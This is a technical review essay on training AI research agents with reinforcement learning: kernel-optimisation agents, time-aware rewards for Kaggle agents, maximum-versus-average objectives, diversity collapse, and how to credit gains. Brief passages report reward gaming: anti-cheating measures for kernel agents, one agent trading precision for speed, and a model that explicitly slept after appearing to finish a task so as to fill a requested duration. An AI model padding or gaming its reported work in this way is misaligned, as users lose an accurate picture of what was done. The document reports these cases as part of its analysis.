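On Level 2, 5.6% of the 8-billion-parameter model's kernels were at least 1.2x as fast as PyTorch before reinforcement learning and 20.0% afterward. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 25.6%, close to GPT-5's 28.6%. Against `torch.compile`, the 14-billion-parameter model's figure dropped to 1.9% and GPT-5's to 3.6%. A compiler would have provided most of the speed these models gained over ordinary PyTorch. On Level 3, which consists of whole networks, only 1.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels were at least 1.2x as fast as ordinary PyTorch.

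### Beating the compiler

CUDA Agent did much better on the harder levels, using a far larger model with more freedom in how it worked. Dai and colleagues started from Seed1.6, which has 230 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time. They generated 6,000 training tasks, mostly by having a language model combine two PyTorch operations, and removed any whose code closely resembled a KernelBench task. The agent can edit files, compile and test code, and run a profiler, which measures how long each part of the code takes. It has up to 150 turns in training and 200 in evaluation.

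| KernelBench level | Seed1.6, faster than compiler | Claude Opus 4.5, faster than compiler | CUDA Agent, faster than compiler | CUDA Agent, average speedup over compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 51% | 72% | 97% | 1.87x |
| 2: short sequences | 16% | 69% | 100% | 2.80x |
| 3: whole networks | 2% | 50% | 90% | 1.52x |

The Level 3 result is the best evidence here that kernel training can carry over to harder tasks, because only about 1% of the training tasks came from a library of larger network modules and nearly all the rest combined at most five operations. The smaller speedup on Level 3 suggests that whole networks are still harder to improve.

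The gain from milestones was almost entirely in speed. When Dai and colleagues instead rewarded the raw speedup over the compiler, the agent still produced correct code for 96.8% of tasks, but the share on which it beat the compiler fell from 96.8% to 60.4%. They argue that a raw-speedup reward favors tasks that are easy to accelerate and is sensitive to outliers.

To prevent cheating, they locked the testing scripts, blocked calls to PyTorch's built-in functions and averaged repeated timings. The tests still accept errors of about 0.01, so the agent can take a milder shortcut and gain some of its speed from less exact arithmetic. In one case study, it switched matrix multiplications and convolutions to TF32, a less precise number format that GPUs process faster. Many users would welcome that change. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the tolerance to 0.0001 when comparing kernels from several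 systems, including CUDA-L1, to better match production use.

### Known patterns or finding the bottleneck?

CUDA Agent's instructions list fusion, better memory access, loop unrolling and many other techniques, so the agent didn't have to discover them. The instructions also rank the techniques by likely benefit and tell the agent to profile the original program first. The comparison models worked in the same loop, and Seed1.6 scored poorly in it, so the list alone wasn't enough. Training must have taught the agent to apply such techniques correctly and perhaps to choose among them.

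Later work by Mahmud and colleagues also points toward known patterns. They trained Qwen3-32B with an extra reward for code structure. A small network scores each program on features such as its memory access pattern and number of threads, which earlier research and NVIDIA's programming guide link to speed. On KernelBench, the extra reward raised the average speedup from 4.3x to 6.41x and correctness from 84% to 93%. These gains suggest that timing alone had not fully taught the model these patterns.

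The 6.41x is the highest figure of its kind among these systems, but Mahmud and colleagues' comparison with earlier work is unreliable. Their table lists 56% correctness and a 0.53x speedup for Qwen3-32B, the same figures that Baronio and colleagues measured for a different model, QwQ-32B, on their own set of 100 tasks.

*daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built on Dr. Kernel's reward and added a written library of techniques. After a successful run, the model describes what worked, and the description enters the library only if a new attempt that uses it reproduces the speedup. Later prompts include the relevant entries. The 14-billion-parameter model beat PyTorch on 70.6% of Level 2 tasks and 32.2% of Level 3 tasks. Removing the library at test time sharply reduced the model's performance, especially on difficult tasks. Some of its skill was therefore in the library rather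 than in its weights, although training with the library may also have made the model depend on it.

There is less evidence that these models learned to find bottlenecks. Dr. Kernel improved when its reward measured whether it had worked on the slow part of the program, but a model can increase that reward by replacing more of the program without diagnosing anything. CUDA Agent had a profiler, but Dai and colleagues don't report a run without it. *Less is more* (2026) targets diagnosis more directly by training a model to choose which profiler measurements to collect for each kernel. A separate rewriter uses those measurements to produce a new kernel with speedup $s$, and the reward is $\max(s-1, 0)$. Choosing measurements is a matter of judgment, but the reward still depends on execution. If the rewriter writes bad code, the reward is zero even if the model chose the right measurements.

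## Why do trained agents drift toward quick solutions?

A faster GPU kernel is better, provided its output is correct. Running time doesn't count toward the score in a Kaggle competition, but agents trained on these competitions can also end up writing very fast programs. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent on the pizza-request task with a standard asynchronous method, the average running time of its programs fell drastically. The agent settled on a logistic regression that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

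### How quick attempts get more updates

If training waits for every experiment in a batch before updating the weights, much of the hardware sits idle while the slowest ones finish. *Seer* (2025) reports that even when the attempts are only text, waiting for the longest answers can take up nearly half of the generation time. Many developers therefore train asynchronously. Workers run attempts in parallel, and the training algorithm updates the weights as soon as enough attempts have finished.

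Yang and colleagues argue that asynchronous training favors quick methods. Suppose the policy chooses method $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, each run takes $d_x$ seconds, and the average advantage is $\hat{A}_x$. They estimate that in a period of $T$ seconds the number of finished runs is

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{d_x}$$

Each finished run of a method $x$ contributes its advantage to the updates. Leaving out the gradient term, $n_x$ finished runs with advantage $\hat{A}_x$ reinforce the method by a total of about $n_x \hat{A}_x$. A method that takes 60 times as long to run gets one sixtieth as many updates.

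Suppose that for 6,000 seconds, an agent is equally likely to choose a quick method or a slow one. Both methods have positive advantages because other attempts, such as crashes, lower the average reward.

| | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 10 s | 600 s |
| Advantage | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Finished runs | 300 | 5 |
| Total pull | 60 | 5 |
| Total pull, weighted by duration | 600 | 3,000 |

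The slow method has five times the advantage of the quick one, but the quick one contributes 12 times as much to the update. Yang and colleagues correct this with a duration-aware update, which multiplies each run's contribution by its running time. This cancels the $d_x$ in the formula, so the slow method then contributes five times as much as the quick one.

In practice, they also divide each running time by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large. In the example, a quick run would have a weight of about 0.5 and a slow run about 30. The balance between the methods stays the same, but it now depends on five slow runs, so one lucky result could change the policy a lot.

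With the correction, the agent found slower but better solutions, such as gradient boosting, instead of converging quickly on logistic regression. One of its high-scoring programs for the pizza task took 115 seconds and scored 0.66. Yang and colleagues compare the two versions of training by running time but don't report how much the correction alone raised the final scores.

### Why running times still fell

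Even with the correction, average running times tended to fall during training. One possible reason is that the formula for $n_x$ describes only some kinds of asynchronous training. It holds if each method gets a fixed share of the workers' time (3,000 seconds each in the example). If a worker instead picks a method at random and always finishes the run before picking again, an average run takes 305 seconds, so the worker finishes about 20 runs in 6,000 seconds, roughly ten with each method. Quick runs then no longer outnumber slow ones, so weighting by duration would favor the slow method far too much.

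The bias is different again if training updates the model before the slow runs finish. Yang and colleagues' algorithm starts more programs than it needs and updates once a full batch of 128 has finished. If it started 256 programs, half quick and half slow, the first batch would contain only quick ones. Weighting by duration couldn't help, because the batch would have no slow runs to give extra weight to. After division by the batch average, every quick run would have a weight of 1, the same as without the correction.

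A similar problem occurs in training on text and software tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short attempts dominate the first batches because they finish first. The developers limit how many attempts run at once on each dataset, and they can discard short attempts that return early. They describe the bias as strongest at the start of training, which makes sense if the long attempts eventually finish and enter later batches.

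Timeouts also push agents toward quick programs. A program that reaches the time limit produces no valid submission, so under Yang and colleagues' reward it earns between -10 and -9.3. The 115-second pizza program scored only 0.02 more than the logistic regression. If it had even a 1-in-500 chance of timing out, its expected reward would be no higher. An agent that chose logistic regression would then be maximizing its reward correctly, and better-balanced updates wouldn't change that. (Complex programs also crash more often, which has the same effect.)

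A program that times out has the longest possible running time, so the correction gives its negative advantage the largest weight. If slow runs aren't as rare as the formula implies, this penalizes slow methods too heavily. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a similar problem in training on long text attempts, where weighting by length gives long failures extra influence. Its method limits this by normalizing each attempt's contribution.

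A falling average run time can also be a good sign. If 10 programs in a batch of 128 hit a ten-minute limit, they add 47 seconds to the average. An agent that learned to avoid those timeouts would lower the average without giving up any working solution.

### Charging the agent for time

A year later, Tian and Yang (Sherry Yang is an author of both papers) proposed the opposite approach. Instead of trying to stop running time from influencing the updates, their reward-rate method charges the agent for it:

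$$\tilde{r} = r - \rho\,d$$

Here $r$ is the script's reward, $d$ is its running time in seconds and $\rho$ is the reward deducted per second. $\rho$ should equal the highest reward per second that the agent could earn. A script then has a positive relative reward $\tilde{r}$ only if its reward exceeds what the agent could have earned in the same time.

The right price depends on the best policy, which training hasn't found yet. A standard way around this, called Dinkelbach iteration, is to guess a price, find the best option at that price, and use that option's actual reward per second as the next price. Suppose there are only three possible scripts:

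| Script | Score | Time | $\tilde{r}$ at $\rho = 0$ | $\tilde{r}$ at $\rho = 0.03$ | $\tilde{r}$ at $\rho = 0.08$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 30 s | 0.9 | 0 | -1.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 10 s | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 5 s | 0.3 | 0.15 | -0.1 |

When there is no penalty for time, script A is best, and it earns 0.03 per second. With a time penalty of 0.03 per second, script B is best, and it earns 0.08 per second. B is still best when the penalty rises to 0.08, so the penalty stops changing. At this penalty, script A has the lowest relative reward even though it has the highest score.

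A language model can write too many scripts to compare them all, so Tian and Yang estimate $\rho$ from past attempts. They fit a probability distribution to the accumulated rewards and running times, simulate 1,000 batches from it, and divide each batch's total reward by its total time. They set $\rho$ to the 95th percentile of these rates, presumably because the average would underestimate the rate the agent's best choices can achieve. At each training step, they multiply the weight of all earlier evidence by 0.3, so the estimate adjusts quickly as the agent changes.

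The deduction for running time also explains why a failed script is treated as having used the full time limit (600 seconds on most tasks and 1,200 on four), on top of its penalty of -10. Otherwise, crashing could earn a higher reward than a good but slow solution. If each second subtracts 0.1, a script that scores 0.9 in 200 seconds has a relative reward of -19.1, while a script that crashed after 0.1 seconds would get -10.01 if only the time it used counted. Counting the full 600 seconds lowers the crash's reward to -70, and no valid script can do worse than a failed one.

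### What the reported gains measure

On MLE-bench Lite, Tian and Yang report an average improvement of 19.2% over the same model trained on scores alone. For each of the 22 tasks, they compared the two agents' mean scores after a fixed running time. They then dropped the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements and averaged the other 20. Like Yang and colleagues' 22% gain over Claude, this average mixes different metrics, so a few poor baseline results could still account for much of it.

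Comparing agents at a fixed running time favors the one trained to save time, because it can fit in more rounds of improvement. This is a reasonable test of efficiency, but it doesn't show which agent would find the better solution if time were plentiful.

The setup also left little room for ambitious solutions. Each script ran on two CPUs, and the prompts told both agents to keep running time low by training on a subset of the rows or features. In the horror-story competition, the reward-rate agent's logistic regression beat the baseline's boosted trees and ran in 5 seconds instead of 13. But its log loss of 0.469 was far from the best possible. The best of 128 programs from Yang and colleagues' smaller model reached 0.404 there.

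The 85.7% improvement on the nanoGPT speedrun is in the margin below the target loss of 3.28. For example, if the baseline reached a loss of 3.273 and the reward-rate agent reached 3.267, their margins would be 0.007 and 0.013. The second margin would be 85.7% larger, but the losses would differ by only about 0.2%.

The baseline also rewarded speed on this task. Its reward was based on the time needed to reach a loss of 3.28, with a bonus worth 20 seconds for each 0.001 of loss below that target, up to a limit. The experiment therefore compares two ways of trading time against loss and can't show the effect of introducing a reward for speed. Tian and Yang ran it only twice, for ten training steps each time, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

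### Efficiency or low ambition?

Whether an agent should prefer quick solutions depends on how much time it has and what else it could do with that time. Suppose a quick method takes 10 seconds and never scores above 0.75, however often the agent refines it. A slow method takes 600 seconds and scores 0.90. The user wants one good solution, so only the best result counts.

| Budget | Quick method | Slow method | Better choice |
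|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 attempts, best score 0.75 | No finished attempt | Quick |
| 10 hours | 3,600 attempts, best score 0.75 | 60 attempts, best score 0.90 | Slow |

Choosing the quick method is efficient when an agent has five minutes, but unambitious when it has ten hours, because thousands of further attempts add nothing to the result.

An agent that maximizes reward per second would choose the quick method in both cases. Over ten hours, 3,600 attempts at 0.75 give a total reward of 2,700, while 60 attempts at 0.90 give only 54. Those totals are meaningful if each attempt solves a different customer's problem, but misleading if every attempt is at the same problem, because a second solution that scores 0.75 is worth nothing to someone who already has one.

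The formula $r - \rho d$ can favor slow options when $\rho$ is low enough, so it isn't the cause of the drift toward quick solutions. In one of Tian and Yang's simulations, the agent chooses between a reward of 1.0 in one second and a reward of 1.8 in two seconds. The first has the higher rate, but if the agent's other work yields only 0.5 per second, the relative rewards are 0.5 and 0.8, and the slow option is better. In a single Kaggle competition, the agent's other work is mostly more attempts at the same competition. Tian and Yang's estimate of $\rho$ counts the full score of each attempt, even if it doesn't improve on the best one so far, and this can make the estimate much too high for a user who wants one good solution.

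Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, went in the other direction and rewarded a model for using *more* of its time. A successful attempt earns a bonus of

$$\lambda \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

where $t$ is the time used, $T_{\max}$ is the limit and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Using half the time earns 71% of the bonus, using all of it earns the whole bonus, and going over the limit reduces the entire reward to zero. On four machine learning tasks, including the pizza task, they found that a larger time budget made little difference, since the first few programs often determined the final score. This suggests that stopping early can be sensible on such tasks. However, their prompt told the model to avoid long-running code and cross-validation, so the experiment didn't test whether slower methods would have done better.

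Rewarding time spent also has a weakness, because an agent could collect the bonus by waiting. Agents sometimes wait when a user asks them to work for a set time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks with instructions to work for a particular duration. GPT-6 Astra usually finished close to the requested time, but in 14 of 158 runs it explicitly slept after appearing to finish the task.

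Their results also show how often extra time is useful. The longest request for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same for nearly two thirds of the tasks and rose for only about a quarter. Claude Fable 5.1 stopped early on 89% of the longest requests, which was often reasonable. On one computer-use task, though, it scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for 60. (That is one run at each length, so luck may have played a part.)

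Fable did adjust how long it worked to the kind of task. The fitted trend implies that when asked to spend 16 times as much time, it worked about eight times as long on open-ended benchmarks, which included research and optimization tasks, but only about 1.6 times as long on the others. Good judgment includes knowing when more time will help, which a fixed preference for speed can't provide. The study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning produced this behavior.

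Developers can also train a model to follow a budget that the user sets. The prompts used to train *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* state an effort level from 1 to 100, and the reward includes a penalty on reasoning tokens that shrinks as the requested effort rises. Training compares attempts only with others at the same effort level. Developers could use the same method for the running time of experiments, with a large penalty per second when the agent has five minutes and a small one when it has ten hours.

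## Does training raise the best result or only the average?

Suppose a steady agent scores 0.60 on every attempt at a task, while a risky agent scores 0.90 one time in ten and 0.40 otherwise. The steady agent has the better average, 0.60 against 0.45. But if each makes 20 attempts and the user keeps the best, the risky agent has an 88% chance of scoring 0.90 at least once, so its expected best score is about 0.84. Even with five attempts, its expected best score is higher than the steady agent's.

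Researchers usually want one excellent result and can throw the failures away. PPO and GRPO in their usual form maximize the average reward, so they would favor the steady agent over the risky one. Both goals would favor the risky agent if it could learn which of its ideas score 0.90, because it would then have the best average as well. The goals conflict when the risky agent can't tell in advance which ideas will score well, or when training leads it to stop trying risky ideas before enough of them have succeeded.

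### A higher average and the same maximum

Si and colleagues built an automated executor that turns the proposer's ideas into experimental results. For each idea, its builder reads the baseline code and writes ten candidate patches. If a patch doesn't apply, the builder uses the error log to revise it, up to twice. The first patch that applies goes to a scheduler, which finds free GPUs, and a worker program then runs the experiment.

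The experiments used the executor on two tasks. In the nanoGPT task, training lasts a fixed 25 minutes and the reward is one divided by the loss. In the math task, the proposer suggests changes to the GRPO algorithm. The changed algorithm then trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems for a fixed time, and the reward is the highest validation accuracy the model reaches.

Si and colleagues used ordinary GRPO to train the proposer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Each task had a single prompt, so all the ideas in an epoch (one round of sampling, experiments and updating) formed one group. Each group contained 256 ideas on the math task and 128 on nanoGPT.

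| Task | Epochs | Average reward at start | Average reward at end | Reward of the baseline code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 40 | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.480 |
| nanoGPT | 68 | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.307 |

The average rose on both tasks, but the best reward in each epoch fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

Even after training, the average idea scored below the baseline code that the proposer was supposed to improve, largely because failed ideas count as zero. If every working idea had only matched the baseline, the averages would imply that the success rate rose from 53% to 71% on math and from 63% to 80% on nanoGPT. The true rates may differ because some working ideas did worse than the baseline and some did better. But a higher success rate alone could explain the whole rise in both averages.

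The nanoGPT reward also varies little with the quality of working ideas. A loss of 3.141, the best Si and colleagues found by any method, scores only 0.011 above the baseline, while a crash scores 0.307 below it. They convert the average nanoGPT rewards to losses of 5.150 and 4.066, but these aren't typical losses for working ideas, because the averages include zeros for crashes.

Training updated only the proposer, so the builder didn't get better at writing patches. The proposer must instead have learned to suggest ideas that the builder could implement. Knowing what is feasible is part of a researcher's judgment, but it is a different skill from knowing what will work well.

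### Diversity collapse

The proposer's reasoning became much shorter during training. Si and colleagues compared the ideas with the longest and shortest reasoning in each of the first 20 epochs, and those with the longest consistently ran successfully less often. They suspect longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which are harder to build. Every experiment on a task had the same time limit, so the run-time bias seen in Kaggle agents is an unlikely explanation.

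The ideas also became less varied. At the start of the nanoGPT run, 51 of the 128 ideas were versions of the same two. One replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a similar way of rescaling the numbers that pass through the network. The other evaluates the model using a moving average of its weights from training instead of the final weights. By epoch 68, these two accounted for 119 of the 128 ideas, which left only nine chances per epoch to find anything else.

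Weight averaging is a good idea, and it appears in the best nanoGPT solution that Claude Opus 4.5 found in a separate search. But a researcher who has tested it a few times learns almost nothing from testing it again.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the math task and stopped each early because they saw no clear gain:

- They added ideas and results from the previous epoch to the prompt, which made no significant difference.
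- They paid a bonus for longer output. The reasoning stayed long, but the total reward didn't rise.
- They penalized ideas that resembled those of the previous epoch. The ideas stayed varied and the reward rose, but not markedly faster than before.

These short runs don't rule out a benefit later in training, especially from the similarity penalty.

### Searching with the same executor

Si and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search, which changes the prompts but not the weights. In each epoch, some prompts contain earlier ideas that beat the baseline and ask for variants that combine their strengths. Others contain a random sample of earlier ideas and ask for something completely different. The share of prompts asking for variants gradually grows.

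| Task | Baseline | Best from search | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math (validation accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| nanoGPT (time to reach a loss of 3.28) | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

The human result on the math task comes from the best student in a Stanford course that assigned it, and the human result on nanoGPT is the public speedrun record in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best math solution and Claude Opus 4.5 the best nanoGPT solution. Only Opus kept improving with more epochs, while Sonnet and GPT-5 leveled off early.

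The search used much stronger models than Qwen3-30B-A3B, so this isn't a fair comparison of search and training, but it does show that both tasks had plenty of room for better ideas.

A language model then sorted the search's ideas into hyperparameter changes, which only alter existing settings, and algorithmic ideas, which need new code. The nanoGPT losses (lower is better) show the conflict between average and best:

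| Model | Share of ideas that were algorithmic | Average loss, hyperparameter | Average loss, algorithmic | Best loss, hyperparameter | Best loss, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.7% | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.3% | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

Algorithmic ideas did worse on average for every model, but GPT-5 and Opus got their best results from them. Rewarding the average result would therefore push GPT-5 toward changing hyperparameters. Part of the advantage in best results comes from having more attempts, though, since GPT-5 had about 677 algorithmic ideas and only 123 hyperparameter changes.

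On the math task, GPT-5 and Opus got their best results from algorithmic ideas, by a margin of about ten points. Sonnet's 69.4%, the highest score, was classified as a hyperparameter change, but that classification understates what Sonnet did. It found that a plain policy gradient worked better on this task than GRPO's more elaborate objective, and it built on that finding in every later epoch, as a good researcher would.

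### Training for the maximum

When training raises only the average, the cause may be the average-reward objective rather than reinforcement learning itself. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on a single problem and returns the best solution found during training. They use the trained model only to find that solution, so they want a task-specific recipe.

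For attempts $a$ from a given starting point, the method maximizes

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R(a)}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this amounts to maximizing the average, and as $\beta$ grows the highest rewards dominate. Dividing $J_\beta$ by $\beta$ gives a number on the same scale as the reward. The steady agent gets 0.60 at any $\beta$. The risky agent gets 0.55 at $\beta = 5$ and 0.68 at $\beta = 10$, so a large enough $\beta$ reverses the preference.

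Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its original version, the advantage of an attempt is

$$\hat{A}(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]} - 1$$

For the four attempts at the leaf-disease task used earlier to illustrate GRPO, this gives:

| Attempt | Score | GRPO advantage | TTT-Discover advantage, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed script | 0 | -1.69 | -1.00 |
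| Working script A | 0.70 | 0.35 | -0.58 |
| Working script B | 0.72 | 0.41 | -0.49 |
| Working script C | 0.90 | 0.93 | 2.08 |

GRPO reinforces every script that ran, whereas the new objective reinforces only the best one. In the new objective, a large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, while a small $\beta$ gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust $\beta$ for each starting point by limiting how far the update can move the policy.

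TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions as starting points. It favors solutions whose best descendant scored high, rather than those whose descendants scored high on average, and adds a bonus for solutions it has rarely started from.

A full run makes 50 updates with 512 attempts each and costs about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on a GPU kernel from a public competition, where the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds:

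| Training objective | Starting point | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| TTT-Discover | From scratch | 5,274 |
| No training | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| TTT-Discover, fixed $\beta$ | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| TTT-Discover, adaptive $\beta$ | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |

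Average-reward training barely improved the best kernel in either setting, which fits Si and colleagues' result. The new objective helped a lot, but only when combined with reuse. Si and colleagues' main runs started every idea from the same baseline code, so changing the objective alone might not have raised their best result. These figures cover one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

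The method also depends on experiments that use little compute. If each of the 25,600 attempts in a run were a nanoGPT experiment like Si and colleagues', which used eight GPUs for 25 minutes, the run would take about 85,000 GPU-hours.

*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) gives further evidence that selective rewards help. It compares rewards for training on three tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result. The mean score was 1.033 when only top-ranked attempts received the full reward, compared with 0.210 when any attempt that beat the baseline received a reward.

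Reinforcement learning can also raise the average and the best together. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports results for a trained proposer on 51 held-out MLE-bench tasks. Its average score over three attempts rose from 53.2 to 58.4, and its best of three from 56.6 to 63.1. Three attempts are too few to show what would happen to the best of several hundred.

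### Collapse without an average reward

Training for the maximum doesn't prevent diversity collapse. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of TTT-Discover on four mathematical problems and sorted the valid solutions by type of algorithm. By the last of six epochs, one type made up 82% to 93% of them.

They then trained five versions of the model together and added a bonus for attempts on which the versions disagreed, a sign that the model had not yet learned much about that kind of solution. This kept at least three types of solution in use on every problem. The best result improved by less than 0.4% on each of three problems, and on the fourth the collapsed model did slightly better. With one run per problem, these differences could be due to chance. Collapse may also do little harm if the model settles on the right type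 of solution.

Collapse doesn't require weight updates either. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with fixed weights that repeatedly edit training code and keep the edits that improve a metric. Over 500 iterations, the number of distinct kinds of idea fell by 50% to 70%, even though the edits looked as varied as before. But when training narrows a model's ideas, the narrowing carries over to its next project.

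### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Researchers who train models on math and code disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, an effect they call sharpening. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first.

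Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems than base models with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but base models overtook them as the number of attempts $k$ grew. This held across several model families and training algorithms. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at $k = 128$. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest elementary math problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

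One cause is that training has no successful attempts to reinforce on a problem the model never solves, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. If every attempt in a GRPO group scores 0, every advantage is also 0.

Some of the later evidence for sharpening is weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

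*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) describes "over-sharpening" on KernelBench. With 64 samples per task, a kernel model produced at least one correct kernel faster than the reference on 18 of 20 tasks. After a few more GRPO steps on five of those tasks, at best 30.6% of individual samples succeeded, down from 53.3% before the extra steps. These percentages aren't comparable to the 18 of 20, which counts tasks with at least one success. Sharpening should raise the share of samples that succeed, so the extra training seems to have failed rather than over-sharpened the model.

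Barnes also found that the correct kernel with the lowest probability under the model was faster than the reference in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for the one with the highest probability. This rests on only ten comparisons, but if fast kernels tend to be unlikely, training that concentrates on likely outputs could stop the model from producing them.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that RL can give agents with tools new abilities. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts and the base model solved 77. On math problems without tools, both solved 84.

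After training, the model solved five of the search questions it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that training mostly shifted the model toward strategies it already had. That is close to sharpening, although a model that uses its existing strategies better can still solve new problems when a task takes several steps.

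Research agents have an advantage over models that only learn whether an answer is right or wrong, because a slightly faster kernel earns a slightly higher reward even when it is far from the best. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' kernel experiment, training without building on earlier solutions did almost no better than drawing 25,600 samples from the untrained model, as the sharpening view predicts. When both could build on earlier solutions, the untrained model stalled at 2,061 microseconds and the trained one reached 1,203. The untrained model may have been able to find each improvement, but with the same budget it didn't find enough of them in a row.

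## How much of a gain belongs to the weights, the scaffold or the search budget?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave the untrained model 25,600 attempts, so they could separate the effect of training from that of search. Many papers on trained agents instead compare a trained model with an untrained one that had a different scaffold or fewer attempts, and credit the whole difference to training.

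A complete comparison would test the trained and untrained weights in each scaffold, with the same total number of experiments. Suppose training takes 12,800 experiments and the trained agent then runs 128 more. The best scores might look like this (the numbers are hypothetical):

| | Separate attempts from scratch | Search scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 128 experiments | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Untrained, 12,928 experiments | 0.64 | 0.71 |
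| Trained, 12,800 experiments in training and 128 afterward | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The top and bottom scores in the first column differ by 0.07. Extra attempts alone provide 0.04 of that gain, and the weight updates add the other 0.03. A paper that gave only those two scores would not show this split. In the search scaffold, the updates add only 0.01, which can happen when the scaffold and the training fix the same weakness, such as frequent crashes.

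Updating the weights also takes compute. If the updates use as much as 3,000 experiments would, the untrained model should get 3,000 more experiments. When an agent is trained for a single task, the gain on that task has to justify all the training compute, while developers of a general agent can spread that compute over every task they later use the agent for.

### What extra attempts can do

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

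$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | 12,800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 72% |
| 2% | 2% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At a 2% chance per attempt, an untrained model will usually succeed at least once in 128 attempts. The experiments used in training matter, as the top row shows. An untrained model would almost never find the rare solution in 128 attempts, but it probably would in 12,800.

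A large $N$ can also hide real learning. If training raises the success rate per attempt from 2% to 10%, the best-of-128 result hardly changes. The average score per attempt doesn't depend on $N$, so it's a better sign of whether the weights have improved.

### The missing run in the Kaggle study

Yang and colleagues graded 128 programs for each task from a model that had already trained on that task for days, while the larger models ran in AIDE for 24 or 100 hours. Yang and colleagues list 100 epochs and batches of 128 in their settings, so training executed at least 12,800 programs per task if each epoch was one batch.

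There is no control that gives the untrained Qwen2.5-3B all of those executions and keeps its best program. The untrained model was run only in the AIDE scaffold, so comparing it with the trained model changes the weights, the scaffold and the number of attempts at once.

The two sides also chose their final programs differently. Yang and colleagues graded all 128 programs with the benchmark's own grader and reported the highest score, whereas an AIDE agent submits the program with the best validation score. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found that choosing the final program by its test score rather than its validation score would raise the share of attempts that win a medal on MLE-bench Lite by 9 to 13 percentage points.

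Training probably did improve the Kaggle agent's weights, since the average score of its 128 programs also rose, although fewer crashes could explain much of that rise. There is also some evidence that extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o's mean score in AIDE was better after 100 hours than after 24 on only 3 of the 11 tasks scored at both times. But GPT-4o in AIDE is a poor guide to how the untrained Qwen model would score with thousands of separate attempts.

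### How much the scaffold can change

A scaffold can produce large gains without any change to the model's weights. *AIDE* (2025) reports that its scaffold raised the medal rate of OpenAI's o1-preview on MLE-bench Lite from 7.6% to 36.4%, and its rate of valid submissions from 63.6% to 92.4%. The scaffold makes many attempts and keeps the best, so these gains combine the effects of the scaffold and the search budget.

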